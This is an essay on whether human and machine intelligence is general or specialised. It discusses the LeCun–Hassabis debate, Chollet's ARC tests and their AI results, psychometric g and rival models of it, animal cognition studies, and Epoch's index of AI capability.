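LeCun tells Manyika that because of these theorems "there can never be a completely general intelligence". If "completely general" means better than chance on average over all possible functions, he is right, and Hassabis had already conceded as much. But the theorems are poor evidence that people in particular are specialised. Every learner does equally well on that average, including one that guesses at random, so by this standard all learners are equally specialised. How wide a range of the world's structured problems people can handle is a separate question, which we can answer only by studying people.

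### Turing machines and finite brains

Hassabis's reply relies on the work of Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a simple machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite list of rules. As far as anyone knows, such machines can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can. Turing also showed that a single machine can be universal, meaning that it can imitate any other machine by reading a description of it from the tape. A person can do this too, by following the rules with pencil and paper. So a person with unlimited paper, time and patience could solve any computable problem that a machine could.

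This lends Hassabis's view some support. A calculator cannot do everything a computer can, however long it runs, but a slow computer can eventually do whatever a fast one does. If people are like computers in this respect, machines can exceed them in speed and memory but cannot compute anything that people couldn't also compute in principle.

Even very simple systems can be universal, though. BF, the tiny programming language used in the practical test of Legg and Hutter's measure, is universal if it has unlimited memory, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. A universal machine can run any program, but something has to find the right one to run.

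No single program can learn to predict every computable pattern, even with unlimited time. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, we can write a second program that runs the first at each step and prints the opposite of its prediction. The second program's output is a computable sequence, and the first program gets every bit of it wrong. Hassabis's claim that one system could learn anything computable is therefore false if read strictly. It holds on a looser reading, because every computable pattern is produced by some program, and a universal machine could run that program.

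Finite time is a much greater limit on what a person can do. If a chess engine examines a million positions before each move, and Carlsen works through the same calculations by hand at a minute per position, he would play exactly as well as the engine, but each move would take him almost two years without sleep.

Finite memory has a similar effect. In his earlier interview, LeCun imagined a visual system that receives a million bits and has to say whether a certain pattern is present. There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs, and each function assigns a yes or no to every input, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible functions. (LeCun mistakenly gave the number of inputs as the number of functions.) A memory of m bits has only 2^m possible states, so a system that could learn any of these functions would need 2^1,000,000 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

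Goldfeder and colleagues use this kind of counting to answer Hassabis. They write that even if brains are roughly universal in Turing's sense, real people with limited memory, time and attention can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". That is correct, but it is equally true of every computer anyone will ever build. The shuffled nerve is a better argument for LeCun's side, because it involves something that human brains do badly and another kind of learner does easily.

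### Chollet's measure

Six years earlier, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, had taken a position between these two. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares intelligence to physical fitness. Someone who runs well will probably also swim and throw better than most, so it makes sense to speak of general fitness. Human bodies evolved on the savanna but can climb Everest. They are also useless in almost all of the universe, from the surface of Venus to interstellar space. Chollet thinks human minds are general in the same limited way. People are very good at finding a short route through a few cities on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining city.

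Chollet thinks measuring intelligence by skill is a mistake. If a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. Neither this inference nor the similar one from IQ tests works for a program, because its developers can give it skill by building in the solution or supplying unlimited training data. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much it practised) and how far the test differs from what it practised. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise an unfamiliar game for ten hours, the one that ends up playing better is more intelligent.

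In the formal version, the system practises a task and then produces a fixed "skill program", which testers run on new situations. The program has skill, but the intelligence belongs to the system that produced it. On this account, a hand-coded chess program is evidence of its engineers' intelligence.

Someone still has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts. Chollet acknowledges that this choice is subjective. He limits the range to tasks that matter to people, because an assessment needs a definite range and he thinks this is the only one we can currently assess meaningfully. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all intelligence on one absolute scale, and calls a human frame of reference "necessary". This combines parts of the capacity view and the human-concept view, because anything could be an efficient learner but which learning counts depends on human concerns.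 *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all that people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one manifestation of intelligence.

### Results on the ARC tests

Chollet built a test on these principles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. To compare humans and machines fairly, Chollet designed the puzzles to require only knowledge he takes to be innate in humans, such as basic counting and geometry, and the fact that objects persist and agents pursue goals. The puzzles use no language or learned symbols, such as arrows.

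Two people who took the original private test, ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). On the harder ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public solved every puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced small games without instructions, in which players have to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of these too. Until recently AI models could not, as the scores in ARC Prize's *Results* show:

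| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, examined one version of GPT-6 more closely in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's score depended on the software connecting it to the games. It scored 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its reasoning between moves. With its reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines learned to finish the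 games.

The number of actions taken is a fair measure of experience within a game, so by that measure a machine now picks up this kind of skill faster than the typical person. But Chollet's definition also requires accounting for priors, which a count of actions leaves out. He wrote in 2019 that testers should not use such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes. An AI model starts the games after training on an enormous amount of text and code, while people start them after years of living and often of playing other games. Nobody has a good way to measure both histories in the same units.

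It is also unclear how far success on ARC extends to other tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests like ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid on ARC-AGI-1 has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases. ARC Prize itself does not call GPT-6 Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

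### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues say that their own proposal is closest to Chollet's, but they object to calling any such ability general. They require a definition of AGI to be feasible, consistent with the word "general" and possible to assess, and in a table of seven entries they find that every definition fails:

- Four entries are inconsistent, because they concern human tasks or economically valuable ones, which are only some of the possible tasks. Chollet's definition is one of these.
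- Two are not feasible, including Legg and Hutter's, because no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment.
- One is impossible to assess. This is OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which would need an ever-growing set of tests. The same words also appear among the inconsistent entries, where the table credits them to other researchers.

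No definition could meet the critics' standard, because one that covers every task is not feasible and one that covers fewer tasks is not "general" in their sense. We seldom use the word so strictly. A general practitioner has a broad practice but cannot cure every disease. The objection to Legg and Hutter also fails, because they proposed a scale, and a scale for height is usable even though nobody is infinitely tall. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to their measure either, because the measure gives simple environments more weight.

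Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. An AI has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure SAI by how fast a system learns new tasks and see no reason to use human performance as the benchmark.

This avoids the word "general" but still requires deciding how to weight tasks, since one system might learn languages faster and another surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks, but leave open what makes a task useful. The comparison also depends on how speed is measured. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people, but its best run cost almost $19,000, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted. Speed alone does not address Chollet's original worry, since a system with the solution built in would seem to learn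 instantly.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold the laundry. Their best example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins far better than earlier methods did. The ARC results are evidence against this view. The best entry in the 2025 ARC competition, a system designed for the puzzles, scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, and a year later several general-purpose models scored above 90. Those models were newer and had much larger budgets, so the comparison is not a fair one, but their breadth evidently did not prevent them from doing well. Goldfeder and colleagues do allow that a broad system could match the specialists by sending each task to a specialised part of itself, but that system would still be a single AI that could fold both proteins and laundry.

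### How much of the dispute is verbal

Much of the original exchange between LeCun and Hassabis is about the word "general". They agree that finite systems have to specialise, and that people cannot learn everything but can still learn a remarkable range of things. Hassabis calls that range general, while LeCun reserves the word for something he thinks cannot exist. LeCun more or less admits that the disagreement is about the word when he tells Manyika that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with".

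They also disagree about how to build more capable machines, which is more than a dispute over words. LeCun thinks scaling up today's language models will not be enough, because they don't understand the physical world well and can't plan in it. He has called predictions of AGI within a year or two delusional. Later in 2026, Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, The Decoder reported. New evidence can settle this disagreement, but not by showing whether human intelligence is general or specialised.

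LeCun thinks human intelligence is specialised, but he tells Manyika there is "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He prefers the term "artificial superintelligence" because it assumes nothing about human intelligence. Chollet also sees no reason to think that human efficiency is an upper limit. If anything, specialisation makes it easier to believe that machines will surpass people, since evolution did not select for the greatest possible skill at chess or mathematics. LeCun's forecast, like Good's and Bostrom's definitions, compares machines with humans domain by domain, so it does not require a single scale.

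## How a single score is drawn from tests of people and animals

The choice of weights matters less if people who are good at one task tend to be good at others, and the English psychologist Charles Spearman found that they do. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in four subjects, in musical talent, and in telling apart two notes of nearly the same pitch. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means that two rankings match perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

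| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **French** | 0.83 | | | | |
| **English** | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| **Mathematics** | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| **Pitch** | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| **Music** | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. The boys' musical talent even correlated more strongly with their rank in classics than with their ear for pitch. Spearman's main results for this school came from only 22 boys, but later researchers have found the same pattern of positive correlations many times in much larger samples.

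Spearman thought that all these activities drew on one "common fundamental Function", and that each also drew on something of its own. Psychologists now call the common part g, for general factor. If he was right, the correlation between two tests should equal one test's correlation with g multiplied by the other's. We can check this without measuring g. Classics, French, English and mathematics can be split into two pairs in three ways, such as classics with French and English with mathematics. If we multiply the two pairs' correlations in each split, the three products should be equal, because each is the product of the same four correlations with g. They are 0.53, 0.52 and 0.47, which is close.

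After correcting for measurement error, Spearman concluded that what the school subjects had in common was identical to what the tests of the senses had in common. One of his corrected correlations was 1.04, although a correlation cannot exceed 1, and he averaged it with a 0.96 from another formula to get 1. Later estimates are more modest. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) puts g's share of the variation in human test performance at about 40 per cent. The rest comes from narrower groups of abilities, such as verbal or spatial ones, and from whatever is specific to each test.

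### Factor analysis on four tests

Psychologists extract g by factor analysis, a family of methods for summarising many correlations with a few variables. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. Variance measures how widely scores spread. If we rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4.

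In principal component analysis, the simplest of these methods, we look for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the variance without limit by using bigger weights. The four tests are alike, so each gets a weight of 1/2. The variance of the sum has two parts:

- Each test contributes 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25, which makes 1 for the four tests.
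- Each of the six pairs of tests contributes 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25, which makes 1.5 for the six pairs.

The total is 2.5, which is 62.5 per cent of 4. If the tests had not correlated at all, the pairs would have added nothing, and the share would have been 25 per cent.

The percentage depends on the method and on the number of tests. Spearman's model sets aside what is specific to each test, so g accounts for only 50 per cent of the variance in the same example. Each test correlates with g at about 0.71, and 0.71 squared is 0.5. If ten tests correlate with one another at only 0.33, the first component accounts for 40 per cent of the variance.

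The first component in this example is the sum of the four scores, rescaled. It summarises the correlations but does not explain them. Whatever causes the correlations, they make the choice of weights less important. Suppose one tester gives the first two tests four times the weight of the last two, and a second tester does the reverse. Their composite scores correlate at 0.87. If the four tests were uncorrelated, the composites would correlate at only 0.47.

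### The same correlations without a general ability

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the data did not require Spearman's explanation. In his model, the mind has a great many small, independent abilities, or "bonds", and each test draws on a random sample of them.

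Suppose there are 1,000 small, uncorrelated abilities, each with a variance of 1, and each test draws on a random half of them. A test score is the sum of 500 abilities, so its variance is 500. Any two tests share about 250 abilities, and their correlation is the shared variance divided by the variance of each test, or 250/500 = 0.5. Four such tests would have the same correlations as in the example above, and the first component would again account for 62.5 per cent of the variance, even though none of the abilities is general.

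The model also passes the check on Spearman's school subjects, because here too each test has its own number and the expected correlation between two tests is the product of their numbers. If one test draws on 81 per cent of the abilities and another on 36 per cent, the expected correlation is the square root of 0.81 × 0.36, which is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. *Measuring mental capacity* concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about how the brain works.

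Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, argues that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point, and notes that Thomson did not claim it described the mind accurately. The argument is partly right, because a person in Thomson's model still has a total, the sum of all 1,000 small abilities. Adding up the four test scores estimates that total exactly as well as it would estimate g in Spearman's model, with a correlation of 0.89 in both cases. But the total is a composite in which every small ability happens to count equally, and two people can reach the same total with quite different abilities.

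A third explanation is that abilities help each other grow, which Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues call mutualism in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). For example, a child who knows more words finds reading easier, and learns more words by reading. In the paper's model, cognitive processes that start out independent become correlated purely through such interactions.

Suppose each of the same four tests measures one ability, and that the four abilities would vary independently from person to person if they did not interact. Now let each ability end up raising each of the others by 16 per cent of its own level. People who are strong in one ability will then tend to be strong in the rest, and the four tests will again correlate at about 0.5.

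### Evidence that could separate the models

Correlations from a single occasion cannot settle which explanation is right, but other evidence, such as the effects of training, might. If g is a single cause, improving it should improve performance on everything, including tasks quite unlike the training, whereas if Thomson was right, training should help only with tests that share the trained abilities. In a commentary published with Burkart and colleagues' review, Ruben Arslan and colleagues say that studies of people have not established that training improves performance so widely. In mice, training working memory did raise g.

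Researchers who followed people over time found that those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in abstract reasoning, and that those with better reasoning made greater gains in vocabulary. Mutualism predicts this pattern, which a common cause alone would not lead us to expect.

A single mechanism behind g would support Spearman, and the best candidate is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Burkart and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.72 between working memory and g, and in some studies the two were indistinguishable. But according to another commentary on the review, every attempt to reduce g to one property of the mind or brain has failed, because each candidate correlates with g only moderately.

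The statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests a geometrical test in his notes on *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*. If a few factors determine people's expected scores on many tests, those scores must lie on a flat surface with few dimensions, like dots on a sheet of paper in a room. Thomson's model doesn't restrict the scores this way when there are more abilities than tests. But chance errors would scatter the actual scores off the surface, so the difference could be hard to detect.

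Test scores are useful whichever model is correct. *An intelligent Scotland* records that Thomson's one-room research group in Edinburgh distributed more than a million tests in one year. Burkart and colleagues say g predicts outcomes such as school achievement, job performance, health and survival better than specific abilities do. According to The Psychologist, about half the variance in scores is stable from age 11 to about 80. None of this shows that g is a single cause. Schoolwork and most jobs call on many abilities, so a sum of many abilities would also predict success in them.

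### Why a machine's IQ does not put it on the human scale

A correlation describes how members of a group differ. If everyone had the same mind, scores would differ only by chance, and there would be no g. An ability that all people share equally therefore contributes nothing to g, even if they could not think without it. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes a long-standing division in psychology between research on the general mechanisms of thought and research on differences between individuals. IQ belongs to the research on individual differences, but people who give IQ tests to machines usually want to know about the general mechanisms.

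A correlation between two abilities in people can mislead when it is applied to a machine. Suppose memory for digits correlates with reasoning at 0.5 among people. Someone four standard deviations above average at recalling digits should then be about two above average at reasoning. The same rule would wrongly predict that a phone, which can store a million digits, reasons better than anyone who has ever lived. The phone lacks whatever links memory and reasoning in people, whether that is a common cause, shared abilities, or each ability improving the other.

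Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance. A test has it across two groups if members with the same level of the underlying ability have the same chance of getting each question right, whichever group they belong to. Otherwise the same score can reflect different levels of ability. To check, researchers see whether the same questions are hard for both groups and whether answers to different questions correlate in the same way. This takes many members of each group, so it can't be done with a single machine. Researchers have looked for a general factor in the benchmark scores of many AI models, but such a factor would describe how models differ from each other, and it need not be the same as human g.

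Invariance can also fail between groups of people. In another commentary on the review by Burkart and colleagues, the psychologist Robert Sternberg recalls a study of Kpelle people in West Africa. The researchers expected them to sort objects by category, but they sorted them by how people use them. When asked to sort the way a stupid person would, they sorted by category without difficulty. They were able to sort by category all along but considered sorting by use more sensible.

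So a machine that answers as many questions correctly as a person with an IQ of 130 may lack the other abilities that such a person usually has.

### Michell's objection

Even among people, scores might give an order without measuring an amount. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that anyone who claims to measure something has a scientific task, to show that it is a quantity, and an instrumental task, to find a way of estimating how much of it there is. In his view, psychologists worked on instruments and neglected the scientific task.

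A quantity needs additive structure. A two-metre rod laid end to end with a three-metre rod matches a five-metre rod, and the difference between any two lengths is itself a length. The Mohs scale of hardness lacks this structure. It ranks minerals by which can scratch which, and gives corundum 9 and diamond 10. But the step from 9 to 10 is not equal to the others, and on some instruments diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

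IQ resembles the Mohs scale of mineral hardness in that it is built from ranks. Testers rank people's results and then convert the ranks to fit the bell curve. Someone who scores higher than 84 per cent of people gets about 115, and someone who scores higher than 98 per cent gets about 130. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130 because testers chose a conversion that makes them equal. If we converted wealth in the same way, a billionaire would be only a few dozen points above a doctor, and nobody could tell from the scores how much money separates them.

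This kind of scale also cannot show how far a machine surpasses people. Because the conversion uses only ranks, a machine that beat all eight billion people alive would get an IQ of about 195, no matter how large its margin.

Michell blames the neglect of the scientific task partly on the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 definition of measurement as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to ...". In *Measurement in Psychology*, a review of a book by Michell, Shalizi points out that by this definition social security numbers are measurements of people.

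Nobody can lay two minds end to end, but in 1964 Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to test for additive structure using order alone. Suppose that performance on a question depends on a person's ability plus the easiness of the question. Now suppose we observe two things:

- Ann does at least as well on question 2 as Ben does on question 1.
- Ben does at least as well on question 3 as Cal does on question 2.

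Ann must then do at least as well on question 3 as Cal does on question 1, because when we add the two comparisons, Ben's ability and the easiness of question 2 appear on both sides and cancel. If Ann clearly does worse than Cal, then ability and easiness do not simply add, however we rescale them. Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, complains that psychometricians, the specialists in psychological measurement, still leave this theory out of their usual training.

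Some psychometricians reply that they test for additive structure indirectly. In the Rasch model, a popular model of test answers, the odds that a person solves a question depend only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If Ann's odds on one question are three times Ben's, they must be three times Ben's on every question. Researchers check whether real answers fit this pattern. These psychometricians also argue that no science can test a hypothesis without relying on other assumptions, so it is unfair to demand this of psychology.

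I think the reply only partly succeeds. If the Rasch model fits, we have evidence of an orderly relation between people and questions, which is more than a ranking. But the same answers fit equally well whether we say that Ann exceeds Ben by a fixed amount or that she has three times as much ability. We cannot work out from the data which differences in ability are equal unless we first choose how to describe them. This does not matter to an employer who wants the best candidate, but it undermines forecasts that machines will be a thousand times smarter than people.

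### General factors within and across species

A ranking that includes machines would have to compare very different kinds of mind, so evidence from animals is more relevant than evidence from people alone. Burkart and colleagues review two kinds of study. In one, researchers test many members of a single species and look for a general factor within it, called g as in humans. In the other, they compare the average scores of different species and look for a general factor across them, called G.

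A correlation between two abilities across species does not imply a correlation within each species, or the reverse. Suppose three animals of one species score 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1 on two tasks, while three of another species score 6 and 8, 7 and 7, and 8 and 6. Within each species, animals that do better on one task do worse on the other. Yet the second species has the higher average on both tasks, so the two abilities would appear to go together if we compared only the species averages.

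The evidence for g is strongest in mice. Researchers test them on tasks such as navigating mazes, telling odours apart and learning to avoid danger. g usually accounts for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in their scores. The figure was 38 per cent in a study of 241 mice, but only 19 per cent in a study of 60, where the researchers concluded there was no g. Mice with a high g also did better on tests of reasoning, such as working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. In one study of 43 mice, differences in fear, senses and movement did not explain g.

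Results from other animals are less certain. One team found g in 99 chimpanzees and got similar results when it retested 86 of them two years later. Another team tested 106 chimpanzees on similar tasks and found two separate factors but no g. That team also found no g in young children, so its method or choice of tasks may have been responsible. Many samples are also too small. In a study of 21 bowerbirds, the first component accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance in six tasks. With so few birds, six unrelated tasks would produce roughly 30 per cent by chance.

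Studies of G look more impressive. In an analysis of nine kinds of experiment on 24 groups of primates, G predicted 85 per cent of the groups' rankings, with great apes at the top. Another analysis used published reports of innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and foraging for hidden food in 62 primate species. G accounted for 65 per cent of the variance and correlated with brain size. But when researchers tested 99 individuals from seven primate species on 17 tasks, they found neither g nor G. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are noisier than species averages, and that species of similar general ability differ mainly in their specialities.

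Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence favours some general intelligence in mice and primates over a mind made up only of specialised parts. Several commentators accept the correlations but reject the conclusion:

- Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch expect g in most species whether or not they have general intelligence, because harmful mutations tend to damage several abilities at once. They also warn against ranking species, since "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat".
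- David Shuker and colleagues suspect that some of G comes from how people observe animals. Where a species lives in larger groups, an observer watches more animals at once and will report more innovation, more tool use and more deception.
- Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea point out that many animal tests require learning by trial and error. An animal that quickly associates cues with food will do well on all of them, even if it has nothing else we would call intelligence.

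Burkart and colleagues had argued that a mind made up entirely of specialised parts would not produce a stable G. In reply, one commentary applies Thomson's model to animals. Because specialised abilities develop from shared genes and brain tissue, even such a mind should produce positive correlations. This reply is plausible. A better test would be to train animals to solve a problem in one area and see whether they can use the solution in another. As of the review, researchers had not tested whether g or G predicts success at this in rodents or primates.

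G is also based only on the species and tasks that researchers chose. Most of the evidence comes from primates, which have similar bodies, senses and brains, so a strong general factor among them is weak evidence that octopuses, bees and computers can be ranked on the same scale.

### Apes and young children

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared humans and apes more directly by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. They chose children who could already talk but had not started school. Ten tasks, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities, concerned the physical world, and the other six, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution, concerned other minds. They reasoned that if humans simply have more general intelligence than apes,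 the children should lead by about as much on both kinds of task.

The table gives the proportion of correct responses on some of the tasks and the averages for each kind.

| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking a reward moved out of sight | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Tracking a reward when its container moves | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
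| Using a stick to reach a reward | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| **All physical tasks** | **0.68** | **0.68** | **0.59** |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Pointing to show where a reward is | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| **All social tasks** | **0.74** | **0.36** | **0.33** |

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, while the children scored about twice as high on the social ones. Neither group led on every task, because the chimpanzees did much better with the stick and the children did much better at copying. The children come first in any composite that gives some weight to both the physical and social averages, but the chimpanzees come first in one that gives enough weight to using tools. Chimpanzees and orangutans are easier to rank, because the chimpanzees scored higher on 14 of the 16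 tasks and only 0.02 lower on the other two.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people have evolved special skills for learning from others and communicating with them, instead of a general increase in brainpower. They also consider that the distinctive human skill might be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, because the children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about causes. That skill would be broader than social skill but still wouldn't give people an equal advantage at everything.

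The experiment has several weaknesses. Humans designed and ran all the tests, which may have helped the children, although Herrmann and colleagues cite earlier studies in which it made no significant difference whether apes interacted with a human or another ape. They chose social tasks that matter for taking part in human culture and admit that other tasks could have given different results. The stick task had only one trial. Participants could score well on some tasks by guessing, which makes the averages hard to interpret. The apes were also much older than the children, averaging ten years for the chimpanzees and six for the orangutans, so a tie at these ages does not show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees are equally good at physical reasoning.

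Adult humans have many skills that no ape has, from mathematics to engineering. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this largely to children's early ability to learn what their group knows, and expect that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. If they are right, much of the difference in skills between people and apes comes from knowledge that many people built up over generations, so that difference is a poor measure of how far apart individual human and ape minds are on any scale of intelligence.

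## Whether the abilities of AI models fall on one scale

Developers test AI models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Benchmarks cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge, operating a computer and many other skills. Researchers can therefore check whether models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on others, just as Spearman checked whether schoolboys who did well in one subject did well in others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, similar to the median of 0.64 in Spearman's table. The correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks of the same kind, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds.

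If one underlying ability produces these correlations, a single number for each model loses little information. If something else produces them, the number may work well for some comparisons and mislead in others.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

AI models are hard to compare by their benchmark scores alone because few have been tested on the same benchmarks. Within a few years of a benchmark's release, new models usually get nearly everything on it right, and developers move on to harder ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for putting all the models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch uses this method to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

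They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. They then assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit more capable than that scores 73 per cent, and a model two units more capable scores 88 per cent. On a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard, the slope is steeper. With a slope of 4, one extra unit of capability takes the score from 50 to 98 per cent.

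An invented example with slopes of 1 shows how the method links models that never took the same test.

| Model | Easy benchmark (difficulty 0) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 2) | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Y | 88% | 50% | 2 |
| Z | not taken | 73% | 3 |

Model X scored 73 per cent on an easy benchmark, and model Z scored 73 per cent on a hard one. Model Y took both, and we can work out from its two scores that the hard benchmark is two units harder. Z is therefore two units ahead of X.

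Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings. They found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. GPT-4, from March 2023, had an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 on its high setting had 2.65.

Only the differences between these numbers matter. The formula would predict the same scores if we added 5 to every capability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. Epoch therefore sets the zero and the unit by convention, as on the Celsius scale. In the published index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150, so a point is one twentieth of the distance between those two models. The numbers look like IQs, but Epoch didn't use human test results to set them.

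Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That equivalence depends on the choice of curve. In the example, we could write the three capabilities as 2, 4 and 8 instead of 1, 2 and 3, rewrite the difficulties in the same way, and let the score depend on the ratio of capability to difficulty instead of the difference. Every predicted score would stay the same, but Z's lead over Y would be twice Y's lead over X. The models' ranking does not depend on this choice. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the same criticism of the intervals, and compares ECI to IQ, whose intervals also depend on the testers' assumptions.

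Ho and colleagues admit that one number cannot cleanly capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. Their formula still predicts real scores quite well, accounting on average for 71 per cent of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. The remaining errors are partly systematic. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicts and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

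The index also weights its benchmarks, although nobody sets the weights by hand. A benchmark counts for more if it separates the models clearly, which makes statistical sense but has nothing to do with how much the task matters. Epoch chooses which benchmarks to include, and if most of them tested chess, the index would mainly measure skill at chess. Ho and colleagues think their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

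### General capability and "Claudiness"

The formula assumes a single dimension, so a fairer test would not fix the number of dimensions in advance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis for this. The first component captures about half the variance in scores. Its weights are all positive and fairly even, so it resembles an ordinary average of the benchmarks.

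That is a larger share than the roughly 40 per cent that g accounts for in people, but the two figures are not comparable because they come from different tests. Many of the models' scores were also missing, and Epoch filled the gaps with estimates based on similar cases. Such estimates tend to repeat patterns already in the data, so they may have made the first component look larger than it is.

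Epoch compared its components with those in random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise. Ho and colleagues say the first two together explain most of the variance. The second component has positive weights on benchmarks where a model works as an agent, for example by operating a computer, and negative weights on several that test vision or advanced mathematics. A colleague to whom Epoch's researcher showed this odd mixture said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, made by Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

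"Claudiness" is weak evidence on its own, as Epoch AI admits, but part of the pattern reappeared in later models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports separate versions of the index for different subjects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On the general index, Astra led by 166 to 164 at the time. Epoch has since changed its statistical method, and *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts the probability that Astra is the more capable of the two at 99 per cent. That figure applies to the general score, so a programmer might still do better with Fable 5.1.

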